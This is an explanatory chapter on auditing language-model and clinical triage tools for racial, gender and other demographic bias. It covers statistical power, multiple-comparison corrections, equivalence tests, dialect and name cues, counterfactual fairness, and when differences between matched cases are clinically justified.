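If the test finds no effect, the audit may have been too small to detect one. An audit's power is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. In simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues, an audit of 300 cases nearly always detected a consistent ten-point effect, but the exact test detected it only 44% of the time with 100 cases, 15% with 50 and 0.4% with 16.

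A common way to report this is to give the smallest effect that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting:

**Smallest detectable effect** ≈ 2.8 × *s* / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of cases and *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided threshold of 5%, and 0.84, for 80% power. In the triage example, each pair contributes +1, 0 or −1, and *s* is about 0.38. With 200 cases, the smallest detectable effect is 7.6 percentage points. If the true gap were the six points observed, an audit this size would miss it more than one time in five. Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many cases, and detecting a three-point gap would take about 1,300. The exact test needs somewhat more cases than the formula gives.

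### Why more runs cannot replace more cases

Running the same cases many times reduces only part of the random variation in an audit's results, though an auditor may prefer it because it takes less work than writing more good cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation in test results into two parts. One comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and repeated runs average it out. The other comes from differences between the questions, and only more questions can reduce its effect on the average.

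In a matched-case audit, the effect of race may differ from case to case. It might be large for vague chest pain and absent for a broken leg. The square of *s* in the triage example is 0.146. Suppose 0.010 of this comes from real differences between cases, and the other 0.136, which is also the average floor, from the tool's randomness. With *R* runs of each version, the randomness shrinks to 0.136 / *R*, but the 0.010 remains. The formula then gives these results:

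| Cases | Runs of each version of a case | Total runs | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 44 points |
| 6 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 11.5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 7.6 points |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 3.0 points |

Running six cases 12,000 times in total is less sensitive to an effect than spreading 400 runs over 200 cases. Repeats still help once there are enough cases, since ten runs per version reduce the smallest detectable effect from 7.6 to 3.0 points. Wang also found that, in comparisons of two models on the same questions, most of the variation usually came from differences between repeated answers.

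The number of cases also limits how small a p-value can be. Suppose the auditor averages the runs for each of six cases and finds that the Black patient does worse in all six. If race had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs. Two of them, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as this result. The p-value of this sign-flip test is therefore 2/64, or 0.031, and running each case more times cannot make it smaller. Young and Matthews acknowledge this limit for the six cases they wrote for their pain audit.

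An auditor could get a far smaller p-value by treating 6,000 pairs of runs as 6,000 independent observations, but the result would apply only to those six cases, not to patients in general. The usual remedy is clustering, which allows for related answers when calculating the error. As *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, if all the answers in a cluster vary together, the whole cluster counts as one observation. Ten chest-pain cases written from one template may also be a cluster. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the calculated error tends to be too small when there are few clusters, so clustering doesn't solve the problem for a very small audit.

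### Correcting for many comparisons

Audits usually compare several identities. Comparing seven identities with a White man on three decisions takes 21 tests. If identity had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. The exact figure differs in a real audit because the tests reuse the model's answers for the White man and so aren't independent, but an auditor who reports only the most striking result will often be reporting random variation.

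The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false finding. With 21 p-values, the auditor sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/21, or 0.0024, the second with 0.05/20, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the smallest were 0.043, none of the 21 results would be significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a broad search for problems that the auditor will then retest.

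Both corrections make real effects harder to detect, so it helps to choose one main comparison in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) chose their main test before collecting data for *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which tested whether names that suggest race and gender affect five models' decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to 36 planned comparisons, and none remained statistically significant.

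### Showing that a difference is small

A result like this does not establish that the models treat everyone alike. A p-value above 0.05 can mean that there is no important difference or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). An equivalence test can separate these possibilities. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. In practice, the auditor checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

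Suppose the margin is five percentage points and the 30 discordant pairs among the 200 triage cases split 16 to 14. The difference is one point, with a 90% interval from −3.5 to 5.5 points, so the audit hasn't ruled out a gap of more than five points, even though McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.86. With 800 cases and the same proportions, the interval would run from −1.3 to 3.3 points, and the auditor could say any difference is probably smaller than the margin. These intervals use the standard formula, which is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred cases, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025).

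A very large audit might find a difference that is statistically significant but also within the margin. Such a difference is probably real but too small to matter by the chosen standard. That conclusion depends on the margin, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases on the smallest effect of interest. For triage, choosing the margin is a clinical judgement, since a five-point margin would accept up to five more Black patients in every 100 losing an urgent level. That might be tolerable for sprained ankles but not for possible heart attacks. The auditor should set and justify the margin before seeing the data, because a margin chosen afterwards could be widened until the tool passes.

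Vohra and Ravikiran took their equivalence margins from disparities that an earlier study of charitable aid had reported. When the models ranked applicants, the margin was 0.067 places. Neither hiring nor triage showed a significant difference in ranking, but the researchers could rule out a penalty that large only in hiring, after collecting more data. In triage, the smallest effect they could detect was 0.232 places, so a penalty of 0.067 remained possible. The margin also has no clinical basis, so even a successful equivalence test in triage would have shown only that any penalty was smaller than the one in the earlier study.

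## What changes when an identifier changes

If the triage tool gives the Black man with chest pain a less urgent level, and the auditor can rule out random variation, then changing the identifier changed the answer. To call this an effect of race, the auditor has to assume that the few changed words conveyed the patient's race and nothing else that could matter, but most identifiers convey more than race.

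### What each kind of identifier conveys

| Identifier | Example | What it may convey besides the intended group |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | "Black man" | That the writer thought race worth mentioning |
| Name | "Jamal Washington" | Social class, age, religion, country of origin |
| Dialect | "ain't", "finna" | Education, region, informality |
| Language | A message in Japanese | The country the patient is in |
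| Insurance | "Medicaid" | Income, disability, access to follow-up care |
| Income | "earns $18,000 a year" | Education, type of work, ability to pay for medicines |
| Housing | "homeless" | Exposure to cold, untreated illness, nowhere to recover |
| Writing style | Typos, capitals, "I'm not sure but" | Anxiety, haste, how reliable the account is |

An explicit label identifies a patient's group most clearly, but developers train models to respond carefully when race comes up, so a stated race may produce a guarded answer that a name would not. Young and Matthews therefore tested their pain cases both ways, for example describing a patient as "a 38-year-old Black woman" or giving only the name Lakisha Washington and her age. Across four models and six cases, neither version produced a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

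A name signals a demographic group only if the reader links it to that group. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this for the names on their résumés, but Young and Matthews chose their Hispanic and Asian names without a similar check. A single name can also have effects of its own, as the low pain ratings for the name Greg Baker showed, so an audit needs several names for each group.

Insurance, income and housing are harder to separate from medical need, because a homeless patient may need different care. They are also not interchangeable as signs of poverty. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit in which homelessness led to harmful changes in priority but insurance status did not.

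Language can suggest a country as well as an ethnic group. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the same symptoms (persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea) in six languages, with 30 runs for each. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic but never in Japanese or Hindi, although it rated the symptoms as almost equally severe in every language. When Wong added that the patient was in the United States, the rate for non-English messages rose by up to 76.7 percentage points. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo cut the rate from 30% to 6.7%.

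Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the model's assumption about which country the patient was in, and advice about emergency rooms can reasonably differ between countries. An auditor who used Japanese text to represent Japanese patients in America could have mistaken the gap for ethnic bias. The experiment covers only one model and one set of symptoms, but it shows why an auditor should state the patient's location in every version of the case.

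### Whether cues for the same group agree

Most audits use one kind of demographic cue and treat the result as the effect of race or gender. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice with 14.8 million prompts. In each prompt, a user asked for advice about health, salary or the law, such as whether to see a doctor after two days of unexplained weight loss. The right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender.

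Tonneau and colleagues used four kinds of cue to signal the user's identity: a first name, an explicit label, a previous conversation with someone from the group, or, for race only, a translation into African American English. They tested LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. For each prompt, they measured how far a cue moved the model's average answer from its answer without any cue, then calculated how strongly these shifts correlated between cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues shifted the answers in the same pattern across prompts.

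| Cues compared, for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of cue | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The kind of cue affected the pattern of answers more than the group did. The patterns for Black and White versions of the same cue had a correlation of 0.98, while the patterns for different cues about the same group had an average correlation of 0.66. The format of the cues may explain part of this. Names and explicit labels both appeared in a line presented as the model's memory of the user, and such a line might shift the answers whoever the user is. A control version that mentions brown eyes helps detect this kind of effect.

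Different cues also led to opposite conclusions about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, the model favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. When Tonneau and colleagues used the direction most cues agreed on as the reference, a single cue gave the opposite result 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures don't show which cue was right, since the majority could be wrong. Some of the reversals may also be small. Many of the comparisons used hundreds of thousands of prompts, enough to detect tiny differences, and names and conversations usually produced almost no average gap between Black and White users.

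One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't link a cue to the intended group. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit label, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect and 8.6 to 35.6% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. All three models identified race from previous conversations less than 2% of the time. An audit that uses names may therefore find no difference because the model did not infer the patient's race.

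The guesses also affect which version of a case should serve as the reference. Without any cue, GPT-5.2 usually answered that the user's race was unknown, but LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo2 guessed White for nearly every user. Those two models may therefore treat a case with no identifier much like one with a White patient.

OLMo2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. Grammar and vocabulary can apparently affect an answer even when the model does not identify the user's race, although a model's stated guess may not reflect everything that influences its answers. Tonneau and colleagues also found that the prompt's reading difficulty predicted the answer in all nine combinations. They recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each separately.

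### Dialect and hidden stereotypes

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) prompted much of the interest in dialect as a cue. Hofmann and colleagues borrowed the matched guise method from linguistics, in which people hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers. They gave language models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writers. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version began "I am so happy". No prompt in these comparisons mentioned race.

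Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In invented trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. When asked directly about African Americans, the models gave much more favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback improved these direct descriptions but had no clear effect on the associations with dialect.

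Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard text could not fully explain the results. The models are now several generations old, and none of the decisions were medical. The results still matter to auditors because they show that a model can pass a test with explicit labels and yet be biased against a dialect.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models to rate paired tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated the African American English versions worse, and naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap. By contrast, Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming African Americans made the associations more favourable, but they named a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues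 labelled a piece of writing.

African American English also differs from standard English in prestige, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of prestige and race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) added formal Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin, which is widely spoken. It measured how strongly ten models associated each variety with positive and negative words about tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English. The models favoured formal Nigerian English over standard American English for tenants, but penalised it in more personal settings such as choosing a roommate. Both Nigerian varieties suggest a Black speaker, so race alone cannot explain the difference between them. The Nigerian sentences may not match how people really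 write, because a language model wrote them, although two native speakers checked them.

Dialect can also affect a medical tool without any stereotype about the patient. Many tools first search a collection of documents and then pass the results to a language model. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested six search systems on 4,999 health questions, each in its original form and in three versions with features of African American English. Every system ranked the matching doctor's reply lower for the altered questions.

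Some of the altered text sounds artificial, such as "how might can that renal functions be monitored", but Tang and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with questions that patients wrote themselves. A hospital that found a dialect gap in its tool would need to test the search step separately, because changing how the language model responds would not fix a poor search.

### Tone, formatting and the clinician's wording

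Patients also differ in how they write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages to four models in nine ways. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or colourful, added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put the whole text in lower or upper case. They then compared the models' advice on the altered and original messages, allowing for how often the advice changed when they reran the original.

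For advice on whether the patient could manage at home, these are the extra changes, in percentage points above that rerun rate:

| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice |
|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 |
| Typos | 7.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 |
| Upper case | 5.4 |

Swapping the patient's gender had only slightly more effect than adding blank spaces. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the models are brittle, meaning small changes of any kind can alter their advice. The gender figure combines men rewritten as women and women rewritten as men, so it does not show which gender received better advice. A language model made the swaps and may have altered other words too. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men, so formatting can still contribute to inequality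 between groups.

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) changed the whole account by having a language model retell each of 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: one clinical, one shaped by money and work worries, and one shaped by family and tradition. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the money and work voice, and 53.1% for the family and tradition voice. In one case, the clinical version described the patient as having no hallucinations, while in the family and tradition version the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Most models then chose a form of dementia that typically causes hallucinations.

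Each retelling kept the original facts, but those in the two patient voices were more than twice as long as the clinical one and often added details such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues found that neither length nor added medical details explained the gap, but do not claim to have isolated the patient's voice as the cause. Realistic retellings resemble what a tool will receive from patients, but they make it harder to identify the cause of a change than a one-word swap does.

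Clinicians' choice of words can also affect a tool's recommendations. For *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They replaced up to 21 neutral phrases in each note with language that cast doubt on, blamed or disparaged the patient. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became a statement that the patient "is insisting" on that rating. All nine models they tested recommended less intensive care overall when the notes contained such language. A single stigmatising sentence changed decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect.

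Huang and colleagues also varied the patient's name, age, gender and race, and found far smaller effects than those of stigmatising language. The comparison is uneven, because a note could contain many stigmatising phrases but described only one identity. Some neutral and stigmatising versions also differed in medical information. One neutral sentence reported eight to ten pain crises a year that typically needed opioids, while its stigmatising counterpart called the patient "narcotic dependent" and a frequent visitor.

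If clinicians write more sceptical notes about Black patients, a tool that reads those notes may recommend less care for them. The usual matched-case audit cannot detect this, because the auditor changes only the word "White" to "Black" and keeps the rest of the note the same.

### Whether "the same patient, but Black" makes sense

Some scholars object to the comparison itself. The usual view is that an employer discriminates if it would have acted differently had the employee been of another race and everything else had been the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl cites a court's statement of this test in support of his causal theory of discrimination, according to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019). The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that this view misunderstands race. The argument of Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*,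 runs roughly as follows when applied to a patient:

1. To measure discrimination in this way, an auditor must compare a patient with the same patient of another race.
2. The comparison makes sense only if the patient's race could change without changing anything else that matters about the patient.
3. Race is not a physical trait like eye colour. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal access to work and housing created racial categories and gave them their meaning.
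4. A person's race therefore affects what their other characteristics mean, so it cannot change while everything else stays the same.
5. "The same patient, but Black" is therefore not a well-defined comparison. The auditor has changed only a sign of race, such as a word or a name.

Suppose the chest-pain note adds that the patient has missed two appointments. If Black patients in that city live further from the clinic, the missed appointments may be weaker evidence about a Black patient's attitude to treatment than about a White patient's, even though the wording is the same.

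Kohler-Hausmann adds that "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it. A difference in treatment alone cannot establish discrimination, because someone also has to explain why the difference is wrong.

People who agree that history and institutions created racial categories can still disagree about what that implies. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and social status. Researchers can't change the whole bundle in an experiment, but they can change some elements and study their effects. On this view, Tonneau and colleagues' results are less surprising, because a name and a dialect are different parts of the bundle and need not have the same effect.

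The legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin offer a different reply. They propose studying the effect of the race a decision-maker perceives, so nobody has to imagine changing the patient's race. The experiment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the patient's race, and everything that happened earlier stays fixed. This suits an audit of a language model particularly well, because the auditor controls every word of the input, and the effect of replacing "White" with "Black" is well defined regardless of what race is.

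However, an audit defended by this reply does not measure the full effect of being Black, which includes worse access to care and any sceptical notes that earlier clinicians wrote. The reply also holds only if the identifier works by making the decision-maker perceive race, and OLMo2's response to dialect suggests that this is not always so.

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) ask what perceiving race includes. Suppose the word "Black" leads the tool to assume that the patient has poor insurance and therefore to rate the case as less urgent. An auditor who counts that assumption as part of perceiving race should leave insurance out of the note, so that the tool can make the assumption. An auditor who counts it as a separate factor should state the insurance in every version, as the chest-pain note does.

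The two designs can produce different results, and statistical analysis cannot determine which design is right. The choice depends on which assumptions about a patient would be unfair to act on. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend this choice, which they say researchers rarely do, but they do not reject experiments on discrimination. An auditor could also run both designs and report the results separately.

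### Text swaps and counterfactual fairness

Researchers sometimes call a text swap a test of counterfactual fairness, but the term originally had a stricter meaning. Kusner and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for predictions based on a causal model, a set of equations that specify how each characteristic of a person affects the others. Let *A* be the patient's race, *X* the other recorded information and *Ŷ* the tool's output. For a patient with race *a* and information *x*, the tool is counterfactually fair if, for every output *y* and every other race *a′*:

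**P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a′*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)**

Here *Ŷ*(*a′*) is the output the tool would give if the patient's race had been *a′*. To find it, the analyst first uses the patient's record to estimate the background factors that race does not affect. The analyst then changes race in the model, recalculates everything that depends on it (a step that a text swap skips), and runs the tool on the new record.

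To illustrate the difference, suppose each Black patient makes exactly one fewer visit to a heart specialist because of barriers to care. A Black patient with one recorded visit would have had two if he had been White. Tool A ignores race and rates anyone with at least two visits as urgent. Tool B adds one visit to each Black patient's count, then applies the same threshold.

| | Black patient, one visit | Text swap: White patient, one visit | Causal model: White patient, two visits |
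|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | Not urgent | Not urgent | Urgent |
| Tool B | Urgent | Not urgent | Urgent |

Tool A passes the text swap but is not counterfactually fair, because the patient would have received an urgent level if he had been White. Tool B is counterfactually fair even though it fails the text swap. Both conclusions depend on the assumed lost visit. If Black patients had not lost any visits, Tool B would be giving them priority, and Tool A would be the fair one.

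A variant of the method counts only some of the routes by which race affects a decision. An analyst might decide that an effect through lost visits is unfair but an effect through a patient's treatment preferences is acceptable. This includes more of the history that a text swap leaves out, but another essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out that the analyst still switches race on a diagram and traces the consequences. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning? (2020)* objects that such diagrams treat sex or race as a cause separate from the social relations that partly make it what it is.

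For a full clinical note, the analyst would also need to know how race had affected each symptom, test result and phrase. Audits of language models usually make the simpler comparison, even when they use the term "counterfactual fairness". Kondapally and colleagues, for example, base their "counterfactual fairness gap" on the difference between a model's scores for two versions of a tweet.

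## When a difference between matched cases is bias

Most audits reason from a changed answer to a biased tool in four steps:

1. The two versions of the case are clinically identical.
2. The identifier is irrelevant to the decision.
3. The tool's answer changed by more than random variation can explain.
4. The tool is therefore biased.

Keeping the clinical text fixed supports step 1, and repeated runs and significance tests support step 3. Step 2 is a medical claim that the experiment can't test, and whether it holds depends on the decision. Homelessness doesn't make a heart attack less urgent, but it affects where a patient can safely go afterwards.

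If the identifier is relevant, a tool that gives every version the same answer may be wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 assume a fair model treats all groups alike. A model that ignored group membership could get a perfect score on such a test.

### Identifiers that can matter

Chest pain is the most common symptom of a heart attack in both sexes, but women are more likely than men to have other symptoms, such as nausea or breathlessness, and to have no chest pain at all. Coronary disease is also less common in women than in men of the same age, especially before the menopause. Lower prevalence makes a heart attack less likely in a woman with typical pain than in a man with the same pain, but the difference in symptoms makes the absence of typical pain less reassuring in a woman.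 An accurate tool may therefore rate a woman's risk lower than a matched man's on one note and higher on another.

Sickle cell disease is an inherited disorder in which misshapen red blood cells block small vessels and cause severe pain. It is most common in people whose ancestors lived where malaria was widespread, including much of Africa and parts of India, the Middle East and the Mediterranean. A doctor who sees unexplained bone pain in a young Black American therefore has more reason than usual to test for it. But race is only a rough guide to ancestry, since a patient recorded as "White" may have Greek or Sicilian ancestors.

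Once the diagnosis is known, race is not a reason to change the pain relief. One case in Young and Matthews's pain audit states that the patient has sickle cell disease, so differences in prevalence between racial groups could not justify treating the Black version differently. White patients with sickle cell disease are still unusual in the United States, and a model might respond to that rarity.

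Homelessness can change the right plan for a patient with pneumonia. Outpatient antibiotics may be safe for someone with a bed and a telephone but not for someone who sleeps outdoors, so a tool that recommends admission only for the homeless patient may be responding to need. Suggesting a cheaper equivalent drug to an uninsured patient can also help, because they won't benefit from a prescription they can't afford. But insurance doesn't affect how much a broken leg hurts, so if a tool estimates different pain levels for two patients who differ only in insurance, that difference is bias.

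Aljohani and colleagues call every change in a model's answer "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for changes with no clinical justification. Their main averages cover race, language, insurance, income and housing. They report ambulance arrival, recent hospital stays and concerns about safety at home separately, because these may be related to how urgent a case is.

When the added line raised concerns about a child's safety at home, Qwen2.5-7B chose a more urgent level in 33% of cases. A nurse might do the same for good reason. The prompt had told the model to ignore domestic safety, so the result shows that it did not follow instructions, but not that its new answers were worse.

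### When a changed probability is correct

Bayes' rule shows how an identifier can properly change a risk estimate when the rest of the note stays the same. Suppose that 20% of the 55-year-old men who come to a clinic with chest pain are having a heart attack, and 10% of the women. Suppose also that 60% of patients who are having a heart attack describe pressure that gets worse on the stairs, compared with 20% of the others, and that these shares are the same for both sexes. All these figures are invented. The rule is:

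**P(heart attack | pressure) = P(pressure | heart attack) × P(heart attack) / P(pressure)**

Counting patients gives the same result:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with chest pain | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Heart attack | 200 | 100 |
| Heart attack, with this kind of pressure | 120 | 60 |
| No heart attack, with this kind of pressure | 160 | 180 |
| Probability of a heart attack, given the pressure | 120 / 280 = 43% | 60 / 240 = 25% |

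A test of invariance requires a tool to give the same output for every version of a case. A tool that estimates 43% for the man and 25% for the woman fails this test, although both estimates are right. A tool that gives both patients the combined figure of 35% passes, but it underestimates the risk for men and overestimates it for women. Invariance here conflicts with calibration, which is the agreement between estimated risks and actual frequencies.

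The size of the justified gap depends on what else the note contains. Suppose the note reported a positive blood test instead of the pressure, and the test is positive in 90% of heart attacks and 1% of other cases. The probabilities would be 96% and 91%, and the gap would shrink from 18 percentage points to 5. Sound reasoning therefore produces larger differences when the evidence is weak. Bias may do the same, so differences concentrated in ambiguous cases could come from either.

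The calculation also depends on accurate prevalences. Suppose 15% of the women were having heart attacks, but doctors missed a third of those heart attacks, so the clinic's records show 10%. The correct probability for the woman would be 35%. A tool that had learned from the records would still give 25%, and anyone who checked it against those records would find no error.

### Race in kidney-function equations

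A difference with statistical support can still do harm, as in kidney medicine. Laboratories use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An equation introduced in 2009 and widely used in the United States also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the data used to develop it, Black participants had, on average, better measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level.

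If the equation gave a White man an estimate of 18, it would give a Black man with the same age and creatinine level 20.9. American adults can start building up waiting time for a donor kidney when their estimate falls to 20, so only the White man would qualify. The multiplier applied an average adjustment to every Black patient, including those whose kidneys worked no better than their creatinine level suggested. It also required a yes-or-no answer about race, whatever the patient's ancestry.

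In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation for kidney function that left out race. This changed how the errors were distributed among patients but did not eliminate them. On average, the new equation slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in others. A lower estimate can bring a Black patient earlier specialist care and a place on the transplant list, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose or rule out a treatment.

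A matched-case audit would have flagged the race-adjusted 2009 kidney equation. An auditor who asked specialists which differences were justified might have excused it, since many accepted the adjustment at the time. Reviewers can also overlook outdated advice. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), physicians and health equity experts rated answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model. Some answers recommended race-adjusted kidney calculators over the newer ones, and most raters did not report any bias in those answers.

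### A changed risk estimate or a changed weighing of errors

A tool might give a woman's chest pain a less urgent level because it estimates a lower risk of a heart attack. Or it might estimate the same risk as for a man but give less weight to missing a heart attack in her. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe a way to distinguish these explanations in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether to send the patient to an emergency department. They used many such answers to estimate the probability at which each model began to refer patients.

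That threshold reflects how the model weighs its errors. If missing an emergency is *R* times as costly as an unnecessary referral, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to refer whenever:

**Probability of an emergency > 1 / (1 + *R*)**

When *R* is 10, the model should refer any patient whose risk is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. When both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Yamin and colleagues calculated the value of *R* implied by each model's threshold.

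The researchers used cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, which had recognised only 48% of the emergencies. The models they tested were good at ranking patients by risk: given one emergency and one other case, they assigned the emergency the higher probability 95 to 99% of the time. But without instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals, the implied value of *R* varied widely between models and reasoning settings. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times worse than an unnecessary referral, it caught many more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from how the tool weighed these errors.

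Under the formula, a justified difference in risk between matched cases does not always justify a different decision. In the heart-attack example, the man's risk is 43% and the woman's is 25%. If *R* is 10, the threshold is 9%, so both need a referral. If *R* is 2, the threshold is 33% and only the man needs one. An auditor who accepts both risk estimates can therefore still object to the woman's lower priority if the hospital considers a missed heart attack ten times as bad as a false alarm.

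The vignettes varied race and sex, but the main results combine all patients. An auditor could apply the method to each version of a case separately. Suppose two tools, C and D, both refer the White man and not the Black man:

| | White man | Black man |
|---|---|---|
| Tool C: estimated risk | 12% | 6% |
| Tool C: threshold for referral | 9% | 9% |
| Tool D: estimated risk | 12% | 12% |
| Tool D: threshold for referral | 9% | 20% |

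The auditor can check Tool C's estimates against clinical evidence. Evidence about how common the disease is could not justify the difference in Tool D, because the tool gives both men the same risk. It acts as though missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral for the White man, but only four times as bad for the Black man. The physicians in the 1999 catheterisation study were closer to Tool D, because they gave Black and White patients similar probabilities of disease but referred them at different rates.

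A different threshold can sometimes be justified. Missing an emergency may be more dangerous for a homeless patient who can't easily return, which is a reason to use a lower referral threshold for that patient. The method also assumes that a tool's stated probabilities are related to its decisions. Most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than a single threshold applied to GPT-5-mini's estimates would predict.

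### More care is not always better care

The sign of a difference shows which patients get more of something, but not whether they benefit. In Young and Matthews's pain audit, wherever a difference remained significant within a single model, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than the White man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often. The recommended dose in the Q-Pain cases they used was always the low one, so giving Black patients the high dose more often would have moved their care away from the recommendation and exposed them to more of the drug's risks, even though it may look like an improvement given the history of undertreatment.

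Stereotypes can also lead a tool to recommend extra tests or referrals. It might add a drug test for a Black patient with abdominal pain, or a psychiatric assessment for a gay man with chest pain. Auditors who count tests and referrals would record either addition as more care, but if nothing in the case calls for it, it may delay treatment and encourage staff to doubt the patient.

In triage, a level that is too urgent is usually safer for the patient than one that is not urgent enough, but moving some patients forward in the queue makes others wait. Qwen2.5-7B chose a more urgent level in 17% of Aljohani and colleagues' cases with an added line about the patient needing an interpreter, compared with 5% when the line was about the patient speaking English. Extra caution is reasonable if staff can't take a full history, but both versions of each case had the same clinical information.

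Auditors should also look for harm to groups they don't expect to be disadvantaged. The version of Qwen2.5-7B that Aljohani and colleagues trained for triage lowered a child's urgency in 5.1% of cases when the case described a better-off neighbourhood, compared with 1.1% when it described a deprived one. They flagged this as potentially harmful because a child from a better-off neighbourhood can be just as ill.

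### Listing justified differences in advance

An auditor can decide before the test which differences to allow. Bellibatlu and colleagues drew up such a list for their audit software, specifying for each attribute and decision which direction of difference is defensible. The software reports differences in that direction but doesn't count them as evidence of bias. These are some of their choices:

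| Attribute | Decision | Difference the list allows |
|---|---|---|
| Limited English | Time until follow-up | Shorter |
| Limited English | Referral | More often |
| Insurance | Urgency or pain relief | None |
| Age | Any | None |
| Any attribute | Stigmatising language in the notes | None |

Specifying the direction of an allowed difference prevents an exception from excusing too much. If the list allowed any difference in follow-up for patients with limited English, a tool that made them wait longer would pass. Bellibatlu and colleagues allow no exception for age because older patients can be harmed both by too little urgency in triage and by too much intensive treatment at the end of life. As a result, the audit may count a difference as bias even when a patient's age justifies it.

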